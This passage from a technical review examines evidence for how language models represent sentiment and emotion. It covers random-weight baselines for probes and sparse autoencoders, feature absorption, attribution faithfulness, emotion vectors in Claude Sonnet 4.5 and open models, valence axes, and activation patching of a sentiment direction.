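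*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) measures how much geographic information survives random layers. Probes that predicted the coordinates of places from the embeddings of their names explained about 45% of the variation. After the names had passed through layers with random weights, probes still explained about 38%. Probes did better on the trained model's final layers than on the random ones, so training had added something to the embeddings.

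The same paper trains probes on each layer of BERT to classify 1,000 IMDb texts by sentiment, and does the same with 100 copies of BERT that have random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. Even a random network gives "superb" a recognisable vector, so a probe can learn from labelled reviews that the word is common in favourable ones. The trained model's advantage grew in later layers, though, and a larger test might have confirmed it.

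### Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | What is random | Do similar words start with similar vectors? |
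|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Yes |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | All weights except the embedding and output matrices | Yes |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | All weights | No |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training | No |
| Control | The input vectors, with a new one at each occurrence of a token | No, and even the same token has a different vector each time |

In the two re-randomised versions, each matrix kept the mean and variance of its trained weights. A language model wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE, and Heap and colleagues scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions largely overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

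Heap and colleagues then measured how token-specific each latent was by computing the entropy of its activation over the tokens in its top examples. Entropy is low if a few tokens account for most of the activation. It rose from early to late layers in the trained models, but was generally lower in the random models and didn't rise in this way. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

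The printed example latents show this difference clearly. For each of the nine latents from the random versions, the top three passages all activate it at the same token, such as "papers", "tasks" or "small". This is often not clear from the labels. The label for the "small" latent begins "Adjectives describing size", and the label for a latent that was active on "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark" is about people or entities with authority. Similarly, a latent for "superb" in a random network could get the label "positive sentiment".

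The best reply to the study also rests on this point. A commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argues that random models score well because they still have single-token latents, which are the easiest to label. The commenter adds that Bricken and colleagues had already tried random weights in their one-layer model and found many latents for single tokens, such as "span" and "nature", but couldn't find sensible interpretations for the rest. On this view, the scores are the problem, and SAEs do find richer features in trained models. Heap and colleagues largely agree, since they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models.

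The reply also limits what the study implies about sentiment. With random embeddings, nothing makes "superb" and "brilliant" more alike than "superb" and "Tuesday", so a latent that responds to ten different words of praise would be surprising. Such a list is evidence that the model has learned which words are similar. But it may have learned this in its embeddings alone, so the most relevant baseline is the version that keeps the trained embeddings. Heap and colleagues didn't count how many of that version's latents looked like sentiment features. One could find out by mixing its lists with lists from the trained model and asking people to label them without knowing which model each came from.

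### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Another kind of baseline keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder holds the direction that each latent contributes to the reconstruction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change. The *soft-frozen decoder* has directions that can change during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The *frozen encoder* has fixed random weights, so training can adjust only the decoder and the threshold at which each latent becomes active.

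They report that these baselines come close to fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Interpretability here is the labels' accuracy in a detection test. The probing tasks include sentiment in product reviews. Causal editing tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

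The last two of these baseline scores come from different baselines, as the results for one type of SAE in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B show:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

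No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. Across all the models and layers tested with several seeds, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. But the gaps are small. On the probing tasks, where guessing would score 0.5, the frozen decoder achieves almost 90% of the trained SAE's improvement over chance.

Small gaps are also hard to measure. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, evaluated one SAE repeatedly and estimated that two single scores must differ by 0.016 for automated interpretability, or 0.035 for probing with one latent, before the difference is reliable. A gap of 0.03 would therefore be reliable for interpretability but not for probing, although the thresholds may differ for other SAEs.

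The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for lists of top-activating tokens, because a list depends on when a latent is active. In the two decoder baselines, the encoder can still learn to respond to words of praise. The high interpretability scores of these two baselines show that a latent can have an accurate label even if its output direction is random or restricted. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Random activation patterns therefore produce some convincing labels, but far fewer than trained ones do.

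The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. If r is a latent's random starting direction and f is a real feature at right angles to it, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in this model. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowers the maximum similarity to about 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the causal editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, which supports their claim that these scores are weak evidence of learned directions.

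One latent in the restricted SAEs has a label about words for kindness and people's positive traits. A plausible sentiment label can therefore come from an SAE with a random or heavily restricted component. But the language model was fully trained, so the latent may still reflect something the model learned about these words.

Trained latents do outperform random ones on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses latents to match terms between vocabularies, and repeats the test with a random encoder of the same width. On biomedical terms, the trained latents scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the random ones in mean reciprocal rank, a measure that is 1 if the correct match always comes first. The random encoder also did worse than using the model's activations directly.

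### When another latent takes over a word

Even a latent that has learned something real may not be a natural unit of the model. A small SAE might have one latent for negative words, while a larger one trained on the same activations has separate latents for bad films, bad food and bad behaviour. This is called feature splitting. More specific directions allow a more accurate reconstruction with the same number of active latents, so training favours them in a larger SAE. Each of the new latents would have a coherent word list, but none would represent negative sentiment in general.

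Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a "negative words" latent is active at "dreadful", "awful" and "horrible" but silent at "terrible", because another latent has taken that word over. The penalty on activity can cause this. Let n be the direction for negative words and t a direction specific to "terrible", at right angles to n and also of length 1. The activation vector at "terrible" is then

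x = n + t

An SAE with one latent for n and another for t can reconstruct x perfectly by giving each an activation of 1, at a penalty of 2λ. If the "terrible" latent instead has the direction (n + t)/√2, it can reconstruct x by itself with an activation of √2, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the second arrangement.

The encoder can easily implement it. If the "negative words" latent projects x onto n − t, its activation at "terrible" is (n − t) · (n + t) = 1 − 1 = 0. At "dreadful", whose vector contains n but not t, its activation is still 1. SAEs that limit the number of active latents have the same incentive, because one active latent can represent what would otherwise take two.

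Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *A is for Absorption*. They found that latents which seem to respond to words beginning with a certain letter fail to activate on some of those words, because more specific latents have absorbed the information about the letter.

The latent that takes over "terrible" would get the label "the word 'terrible'", even though its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with n. Removing the "negative words" latent to test its effect would leave the negative meaning of "terrible" in place. Checking which latents are active on each common word from a sentiment lexicon would help reveal such gaps.

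Better training methods can reduce both problems. *C²R* (2026) reports less splitting and absorption than other methods with similarly accurate reconstructions, but neither disappears.

### Different runs and different sizes

The latents also depend on the seed, the number that determines an SAE's random starting weights. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose (2025) that SAEs differing only in their seed share only about 30% of their features. A researcher who finds a convincing sentiment latent in one SAE therefore can't assume that training with a different seed would produce it.

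Such differences are possible because many sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

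Even when individual latents differ between two runs, a group of latents from each run can span the same space. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) distinguishes this kind of agreement from agreement between individual latents. Suppose one run has latents for positive polarity, p, and intensity, i, while a second run has latents for strong praise, (i + p)/√2, and strong criticism, (i − p)/√2. The word lists would differ, but both pairs of latents span the same plane.

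Training larger SAEs doesn't produce one correct division into features either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, and some added information that the smaller SAEs lacked. They also trained a second SAE on the directions of the first SAE's latents, which split many of them into parts. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A latent for "dreadful" might similarly split into negative polarity, high intensity and a grammatical role.

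Studying groups of latents may therefore be better than searching for a single sentiment latent. Korznikov and colleagues' probing results give this some support. In five of six combinations of model, layer and SAE type, the trained SAE's lead over the best baseline was larger when the probe could use five latents instead of one.

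## Evidence from probes and labelled text

Researchers can start with a feature and use its top-activating tokens to find a description, or they can start with a concept. For sentiment, they collect texts that people have labelled as favourable or unfavourable, then look for a direction in the model's activations that separates the two groups. The direction's label comes from these texts, so its top-activating tokens can be used to check that label.

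### Finding a direction from labelled text

A logistic probe turns an activation vector x into a probability that the text is favourable:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · x + b)))

Training adjusts w and b so that p is close to 1 for favourable texts and close to 0 for unfavourable ones. The vector w is then the sentiment direction. A difference-of-means direction needs no training:

v = (mean of x over favourable texts) − (mean of x over unfavourable texts)

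The difference of means and a logistic probe can give different directions. Suppose x has two entries, s + n and n, where s is +1 for favourable texts and −1 for unfavourable ones, and n is something unrelated, such as how much longer than average the text is. If n has the same average in both groups, the difference of means is (2, 0), which picks out only the first entry, a mix of sentiment and length. A logistic probe can do better with w proportional to (1, −1), because (s + n) − n = s. The probe therefore gives a large weight to the second entry, which contains no information about sentiment by itself. Similarly, an SAE latent can have a large weight in an accurate sentiment probe even though its top tokens have nothing to do with sentiment.

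A sentiment lexicon, a list of words with human sentiment ratings, is a third kind of labelled data. Researchers run the model on each word, project the activations onto a direction, and correlate the projections with the ratings. This tests only word polarity, because each word appears without context.

A probe can accurately detect information that the model doesn't use. Suppose sentiment lies along a direction d that is at right angles to every weight vector in the later layers. A probe on d could be 100% accurate, but changing the sentiment component would not affect the model's predictions, except through rescaling between layers. A probe can also rely on something correlated with sentiment. If favourable reviews in the training set mention awards more often, the probe's weights may partly represent awards. Testing the probe on other kinds of text can reveal this problem.

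### A sentiment probe on 32,768 latents

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained a sentiment probe on SAE latents and then tested which latents affect the model. They used GPT-2 Small, an SAE with 32,768 latents for the residual stream at layer 7, and about 67,000 short texts from film reviews. For each text, they recorded the latents' activations at the last token. A penalty during training set all but about 1,400 of the probe's weights to zero.

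The probe classified 76.1% of new texts correctly. A baseline that only counted words from a sentiment lexicon got 62.9%, so the latents contain information that the listed words don't. However, a lexicon leaves out many words that hint at an opinion, so a baseline that counted every word would be a harder test. The probe's accuracy is also modest compared with that of Donnelly and Roegiest's probes on the 2017 recurrent network, which reached about 92% on reviews from the same treebank.

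Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested whether the 20 latents with the highest importance scores were simply word detectors, by correlating each one's activation with whether the text contained a lexicon word. The average absolute correlation was 0.063, far below the 0.25 threshold they had set in advance for strong word tracking. They conclude that the probe does more than spot sentiment words.

But this second check could easily miss a word detector. A latent that detects "superb" is active at that word, but the check used activations only from the last token. Rare words also give low correlations. If half of all texts contained a lexicon word and 1% contained "superb", a perfect detector of "superb" would correlate at only 0.10 with the presence of any lexicon word, even using activations from every token. If "superb" were the last token in a tenth of the texts that contain it, the correlation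 at the last token would be 0.03. The 13-point gap in accuracy is therefore better evidence than the low correlation.

### Importance scores that agree with each other

The importance scores come from attribution methods, which divide a probe's output for one text among the latents. For a linear probe, the score of latent j is

φ_j = w_j (x_j − μ_j)

where μ_j is the latent's average activation over 100 background texts. Three common methods (SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input) all reduce to this formula when the probe is linear. To get a real comparison, Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a second probe, a small neural network, on 116 latents that were active in at least 5% of texts and had a non-zero weight in the linear probe. In a neural network, the effect of one latent depends on the others, and the methods handle this differently. SHAP averages a latent's effect over different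 combinations of the other latents. Integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to the latent on a path from average activations to the actual ones, and gradient × input uses the sensitivity at the actual activations only.

The three methods ranked the 116 latents fairly similarly, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. All three explain the probe, which isn't part of the language model, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the top latents matter to the model.

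Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore steered GPT-2 with each latent in turn and measured how much the logit for "wonderful" changed relative to the logit for "awful". The size column below shows whether latents with larger scores had larger effects, and the direction column shows whether the sign of the score predicted which word gained. All values are rank correlations, and an asterisk marks those that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

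| Probe | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All three attribution methods | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The attribution scores predicted the size of an effect only weakly and did not predict its direction. In a smaller ablation test on 20 randomly chosen latents, none of their correlations was significant, though a sample that small could miss a moderate correlation.

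The linear probe's scores in the table fail to predict direction because they are averages over 2,000 texts. Each score equals w_j times the difference between the latent's average activation in those texts and in the background texts. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the sign of this difference is mostly chance, and the score no longer preserves the sign of w_j, which was the one good predictor of direction. For example, if w_j is 2 and the averages are 0.50 and 0.47, the score is +0.06. With a different background sample that averages 0.53, it would be −0.06.

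Xie and Al-Moubayed ablated latents one at a time in 100 texts and compared the effects with each text's own attribution scores. Among active latents, the correlation with direction was 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural network. These correlations are low, though much better than those for the averaged scores (−0.311 and −0.438). A list of "sentiment latents" chosen by attribution would describe the probe much better than it describes GPT-2.

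### Inserting and deleting a sentiment word

In an ordinary review, nobody knows in advance which latents ought to matter. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore made 100 pairs of texts for each of two kinds of edit. For deletions, they removed the only lexicon word from a text. For insertions, they added a clause such as "it was superb" to a text with no lexicon word. GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions.

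They then tested whether the attribution scores could identify the latents whose activations had changed. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed latent has a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Edit | Attribution for the individual text | Averaged attribution | Probe weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word inserted | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.610 |
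| Word deleted | 0.520 | 0.509 | 0.503 |

The scores recovered inserted sentiment fairly well but barely recovered deleted sentiment. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many latents, each by too little to detect. They warn that attribution finds the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence.

The two edits also differ in position, which may explain part of the gap. The inserted clause is at the end of the text, next to the token where the latents are recorded, while a deleted word could be anywhere. Inserting the clause at the beginning would show how much of the 0.792 depends on position. All these results come from one layer of one small model, so the exact numbers may not hold for other layers or models.

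### Comparing a probe with GPT-4's labels

A probe can also help test labels that a language model has written. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), using three small models they had first trained to write positive continuations of film reviews. The reward was the sum of the words' scores in the VADER lexicon, divided by 5 and limited to the range −10 to 10. It ignored context, so "not great" scored the same as "great" if "not" had no score of its own. The training therefore encouraged the models to represent the polarity of individual words.

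To train a linear probe, Marks and colleagues wrote sets of three sentences that differed in one word, such as "That movie was great", "okay" and "awful". They used the distance between the SAE outputs for "great" and "okay" as a positive score, and the distance between those for "awful" and "okay" as a negative score. The probe learned to predict these scores from the activations at single words.

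The probes' predictions had the same sign as the VADER ratings for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative words. The ranking of words was much less accurate. Marks and colleagues measured it with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The values of τ in the three models were 0.023, 0.042 and 0.093, and only the last was significant. These low values are hard to reconcile with the accuracy on signs. If half the words were positive and half negative, getting that many signs right would by itself put τ above 0.3. The probes clearly learned something about polarity, but it is unclear how much they learned about its strength.

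GPT-4 separately wrote labels for some of the latents and judged from each label whether the latent was relevant to producing positive text. Marks and colleagues found that the latents it had judged relevant were active on 14% to 20% of the inputs that the probe rated strongly positive, compared with 4% to 9% for the average latent. This suggests that the labels and the probe pick out some of the same information. But the relevant latents might be more active on all text, so comparing their activity on positive and negative inputs would have been a better test.

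Setting the relevant latents to zero lowered the average reward from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and made no difference in the third. The reported results don't include the effect of setting the same number of other latents to zero, so the two decreases are only weak evidence that GPT-4 identified latents that the models use for sentiment.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

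The most extensive study of this kind is Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, using the same 100 topics for every emotion. They ran the model on these stories and averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. If m_e is the average over all the stories for emotion e, the emotion vector is

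v_e = m_e − (1/171) Σ m_k

where the sum runs over all 171 emotions. Because every emotion has the same topics, differences in topic should mostly cancel.

The vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues ran the model on emotionally neutral conversations and found the directions p₁, p₂, … along which the activations varied most, keeping enough of them to account for half the variance. They then removed these directions from each vector:

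v′ = v − Σ (v · p_k) p_k

For example, if v = (3, 4) and the only neutral direction is (0, 1), then v′ = (3, 0). This removes common sources of variation in neutral text, but it can't remove a confound that appears only in emotional stories, such as a typical way of describing tears.

The vectors already had names, and top examples and promoted tokens served as checks. In a large collection of other documents, the passages that activated each vector most strongly illustrated the emotion it was named for. The "sad" vector promoted "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and the "desperate" vector promoted "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt".

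Two further tests used text without emotion words. In one, people described situations to the assistant, such as a daughter's first steps or a break-in, and the matching emotion vectors tended to be the most active just before the assistant's reply. In the other, the prompts were identical except for a number. One template was "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and the activations of the emotion vectors changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous. Strong words can't explain this change, because only the number varied. A vector could still respond to large numbers in general, but Sofroniew and colleagues made this explanation less likely by using several templates with different quantities. A similar test for polarity could vary the number of stars in "I gave the film {X} stars out of ten".

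### From probes to preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect the model's choices. They wrote 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping to defraud elderly people, and had the model choose between every possible pair. From these choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity, as is done for chess players. Separately, they measured how active each emotion vector was while the model read the activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

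This is only a correlation between activations and choices, so the researchers also intervened. They added an emotion vector to the activations at the words describing half of the activities, left the other half unchanged, and repeated the choices. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen over another half the time would be chosen 77% of the time after gaining 212 points.

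They did this for 35 vectors. The better a vector's activation had predicted the model's preferences, the more steering with it changed them, with a correlation of 0.85. If the vectors had only reflected information that the model ignored, steering with "blissful" should have had no particular effect on its preferences. The result doesn't show that the vectors contribute as much in ordinary use, since steering can produce activations that rarely occur naturally. It also concerns preferences between activities, and a vector that affects those might have little to do with how the model judges a film review.

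### The same vectors in open models

Other researchers have repeated the analysis on models with public weights. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, generated another 205,200 stories with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and extracted the 171 vectors from Gemma 2 27B, a model not trained as an assistant. Both studies then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the 171 vectors differ most. This step uses no human ratings, but the direction was close to polarity, which psychologists call valence. Across 45 emotions, its correlation with human valence ratings was 0.81 in Claude and 0.72 in Gemma.

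The next component correlated with arousal, which runs from calm to excited. Arousal is similar to intensity but not the same, since "utterly exhausted" is a strong expression of a low-arousal state. The correlation was 0.67 in Gemma and 0.66 in Claude, but the Gemma result depended on the layer and on using all 171 emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

Of the 171 emotions, 93 are on the negative half of Gemma's valence axis. This negative tilt comes from the word list, which contains more unpleasant emotions than pleasant ones. Hollowell compared Gemma's placements with a lexicon of human valence ratings, which covered 161 of the words, and found that Gemma did not place the emotions further towards the negative end than the ratings predicted. The ratings alone predicted 101 negative emotions among the 161, and Gemma had 88.

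van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, extracted vectors from two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with nine stories per emotion. They used two sets of stories, one written by each model. At the best layer, the correlation with valence was 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. Choosing the best of 30 to 40 layers makes these values somewhat flattering, but the correlations were high for both sets of stories. For arousal, the source of the stories mattered a great deal. With the stories that Gemma had written, the correlation reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma. With those that Apertus had written, it was never above 0.21 in either model. A researcher with only the second set might have concluded that these models barely represent arousal.

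In Gemma-4-E4B, the valence correlation also collapsed soon after its peak. With one set of stories, it fell from its maximum at about layer 16 to almost zero by layer 18. However, the overall arrangement of the emotion vectors stayed much the same, so van der Ben and colleagues think the information about valence was still there, although no longer on the first component. Failing to find a concept along one direction is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks it. The researchers didn't test whether changing any of these vectors affects the models' output.

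### How much comes from the words alone

The stories were not supposed to name their emotions, and Hollowell found none that did in a sample of 300. But stories about grief still use different words from stories about joy. To measure how much these word differences contribute, Hollowell built vectors from the input embeddings of the words in each story, without running any of the model's layers. Their valence correlation was 0.48 (23% of variance explained), compared with 0.72 (52%) for the vectors from layer 31. For arousal, the correlation rose from 0.18 with the input embeddings to 0.67 at layer 31.

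A follow-up study, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), found similar results in Gemma 2 models of three sizes, each with and without assistant training. The valence correlation was between 0.71 and 0.78 in the full models and between 0.48 and 0.51 with embeddings alone. A good part of the valence axis therefore requires no processing of context. Anyone who claims that a direction represents the polarity of a whole text should show how far it outperforms the embedding baseline.

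### A good direction with a poor list

The emotion vectors have labels from another source, so they can be used to test how reliable a list of top-activating tokens is. Hollowell ran Gemma on 47,274 documents and found the single token with the highest activation for each vector. For 90 of the 171 vectors (52.6%), this token was a number, a punctuation mark, white space or a function word such as "the". For random directions, the figure was 66%.

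Many of these numbers were part of the placeholder "NAME_1", which had replaced people's names in one of the collections. In a phrase such as "NAME_1 was overjoyed", the peak was on the digit. The vectors for "desperate" and "surprised" often peaked at words like "don't" and "couldn't". Both also had a patent for a combustion engine among their top passages.

Hollowell also looked at the top 20 documents for each emotion. Of these 3,420 documents, 148 contained the emotion's own name, and the activation peaked at that word in only nine of them (6.1%). Closely related emotions were also hard to tell apart. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family had the same top token in the same document.

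The passages around these directions' peaks usually expressed the right kind of emotion, but a researcher who found one of the directions without knowing its origin would probably call it uninterpretable or label it "numbers in placeholders". Every vector was also more active on the stories it came from than on ordinary text, typically by about two standard deviations, which is partly expected given that origin.

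One possible explanation is that models collect information about earlier words at positions such as commas and names, as Tigges and colleagues found for sentiment. Another is that the placeholders are unusual tokens with extreme activations in many directions. Hollowell's data can't distinguish between the two. In either case, a list of single tokens, whether messy or tidy, doesn't show whether a direction has a clear meaning.

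### Valence axes

The emotion vectors can also be combined into a single direction for polarity. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Reddit comments that people had labelled as neutral or with one of 27 emotions. For each emotion, they subtracted the average activation on neutral comments from the average on comments with that emotion. They then looked for the combination of principal components that best predicted the model's own ratings of how pleasant each emotion is.

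In Llama 3.1 8B, this combination matched the ratings with a correlation of 0.97. This is weak evidence by itself, since a regression with several components can fit 27 points closely. A more informative test used 44,728 English words with human ratings. At the best layer, a word's position on the axis had a correlation of 0.71 with its valence rating. The correlation for arousal was only 0.23, perhaps because a word's arousal depends more on the situation. Steering along the valence axis also made the model's answers to neutral prompts more positive or more negative, according to two separate measures. The lexicon test shows that the axis tracks the polarity of single words well, but it doesn't show how the axis responds to negated phrases such as "not superb".

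Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used logistic probes to study similar comments. They trained one probe for each pair of emotions and treated its accuracy as the distance between the two. From these distances they drew a map of the emotions and compared it with a map based on human ratings of valence and arousal. The two maps matched better than chance in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B. However, the models were classifying the comments at the time, and Choi and Weber trained the probes only on comments that the models classified correctly, which were fewer than one in five. The probes may therefore have detected the answer the model was about to give, as well as its representation of the comment.

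Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, wrote nine very short stories, eight for different emotions and one neutral, and had a language model paraphrase each 50 times. They averaged the activations at the last token for each story and took the first principal component of the nine averages as the valence axis. In Qwen3-4B, this axis separated favourable from unfavourable film reviews with an AUROC of 0.832, although they used no labelled reviews to construct it.

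Radwan and colleagues extracted the axis from 14 models and compared the positions of 28 film clips' descriptions on it with people's ratings of how pleasant the clips were. The correlation was above 0.85 for seven of the models, including all six sizes of Qwen3, and below 0.3 for three older or smaller models. The axis is common in recent models, but a given model may lack it.

As a control, they replaced the content words in the nine stories with invented, English-sounding words and kept the grammar and function words. The AUROC fell to about 0.52, close to chance, so the axis doesn't come from sentence structure or a quirk of the templates. But the control doesn't separate word polarity from polarity in context, because it removed both. Shuffling each story's words would keep them but destroy most of the context, so an axis that survived shuffling would probably depend on the words.

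Radwan and colleagues also tested how much of the information about sentiment lies on this axis. A probe trained on the full activations of Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.909 on film reviews, and a new probe trained after they removed the axis had an AUROC of 0.907. The new probe could compensate for almost all of the loss by using other directions, as Donnelly and Roegiest's probes did without the sentiment neuron. A language model's later layers aren't retrained after the removal, so the small drop doesn't show that the model could do without the axis.

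## Evidence from patching and ablating a sentiment direction

Researchers can test directly whether a language model uses a sentiment direction by changing it while the model runs. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough study of this kind. An earlier version, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), contains some further results. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 and with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

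### Three ways to find the direction

Tigges and colleagues began with template reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". In each review, the adjective and the verb are either both positive or both negative. They used three methods to look for a sentiment direction in the residual stream vectors at the adjectives.

*K-means* sorts the vectors into two groups so that each vector is close to the average of its group. The direction runs from one average to the other. The method uses no labels, and here it needed only 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives.

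*Logistic regression* is the probe from the previous section. The direction is its weight vector, scaled to length 1.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) chooses a direction by its effect on the model's output. It relies on a form of activation patching that changes only one direction. Let a be the activation vector in one review, a′ the vector at the same position in a review with the opposite opinion, and d a direction of length 1. The patched vector is

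a_new = a + (d · a′ − d · a) d

For example, if d = (0.6, 0.8), a = (2, 1) and a′ = (−2, −1), the two projections are 2 and −2, so a_new = (2, 1) − 4d = (−0.4, −2.2). Its projection onto d is now −2, matching the other review, and the component perpendicular to d is unchanged. DAS patches many pairs of reviews in this way and adjusts d to shift the model's output as far as possible toward the continuation that suits the other review.

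Tigges and colleagues conclude that k-means, logistic regression and DAS all approximate the same sentiment direction. In the first layer of Pythia-2.8B, the k-means and logistic regression directions had a cosine similarity of 0.95. The DAS direction had a similarity of 0.86 with the logistic regression direction and 0.82 with the k-means direction, while a random direction had at most 0.02 with any of the three.

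### What lies along the direction

To test whether the direction tracks sentiment in ordinary text, they ran the models on web pages from OpenWebText. They divided the range of activations into 20 equal-width intervals, sampled 20 tokens from each, and had GPT-4 classify each token as positive, neutral or negative in its context. Among the most extreme 0.1% of tokens at either end in GPT-2 Small, the activation matched GPT-4's label more than 90% of the time. The figure varies somewhat by method and model. In the 2023 version, it is 78% for k-means and 89% for logistic regression in GPT-2 Small, and 81% to 91% in Pythia-2.8B.

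A wide region of mostly neutral tokens lies between the two ends of the sentiment direction. If the direction were a smooth scale of polarity, mildly positive words would fill the space between neutral words and "superb". Tigges and colleagues interpret the neutral region as a sign of superposition, in which other features produce small values along the sentiment direction. A list of top-activating tokens would come from the ends, where the sentiment label fits well. In a corpus of 3.1 million tokens, the two ends contain about 6,200 tokens, and the other 99.8% could look quite different.

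This test mostly concerns word polarity, because it uses the first layer, where a vector still depends largely on its own token. GPT-4's input also included about ten tokens after each word, which the model had not yet processed. The direction isn't specific to adjectives. In GPT-2 Small, k-means groups fitted to adjectives separated positive from negative verbs perfectly in layers 1 to 11. They were less accurate on adverbs that hint at a mood, in sentences about how a traveller walked. Accuracy on these adverbs was at chance (50%) before the first layer and peaked at 84% in layer 6.

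### Swapping the sentiment of film reviews

Tigges and colleagues tested the direction's causal effect by patching it in Pythia-1.4B and recording how often the model's preference switched between positive and negative. They used template reviews with new adjectives, and 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They kept only treebank phrases that the model classified correctly, and paired phrases that had the same number of tokens. The last column gives the average shift in the logits, where 0% means no change, 50% means no remaining preference and 100% means an exact reversal.

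| Direction | Template reviews flipped | Treebank phrases flipped | Average shift on treebank phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0% | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% | 30.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% | 22.1% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The DAS direction came only from template reviews, but patching it at a single layer changed more than half of the model's judgements on real reviews. This result is for the best layer, which slightly inflates it. In the 2023 version, the directions transferred best to the treebank near the middle of the model. A direction that merely reflected the input embeddings would probably have worked best in the first layer.

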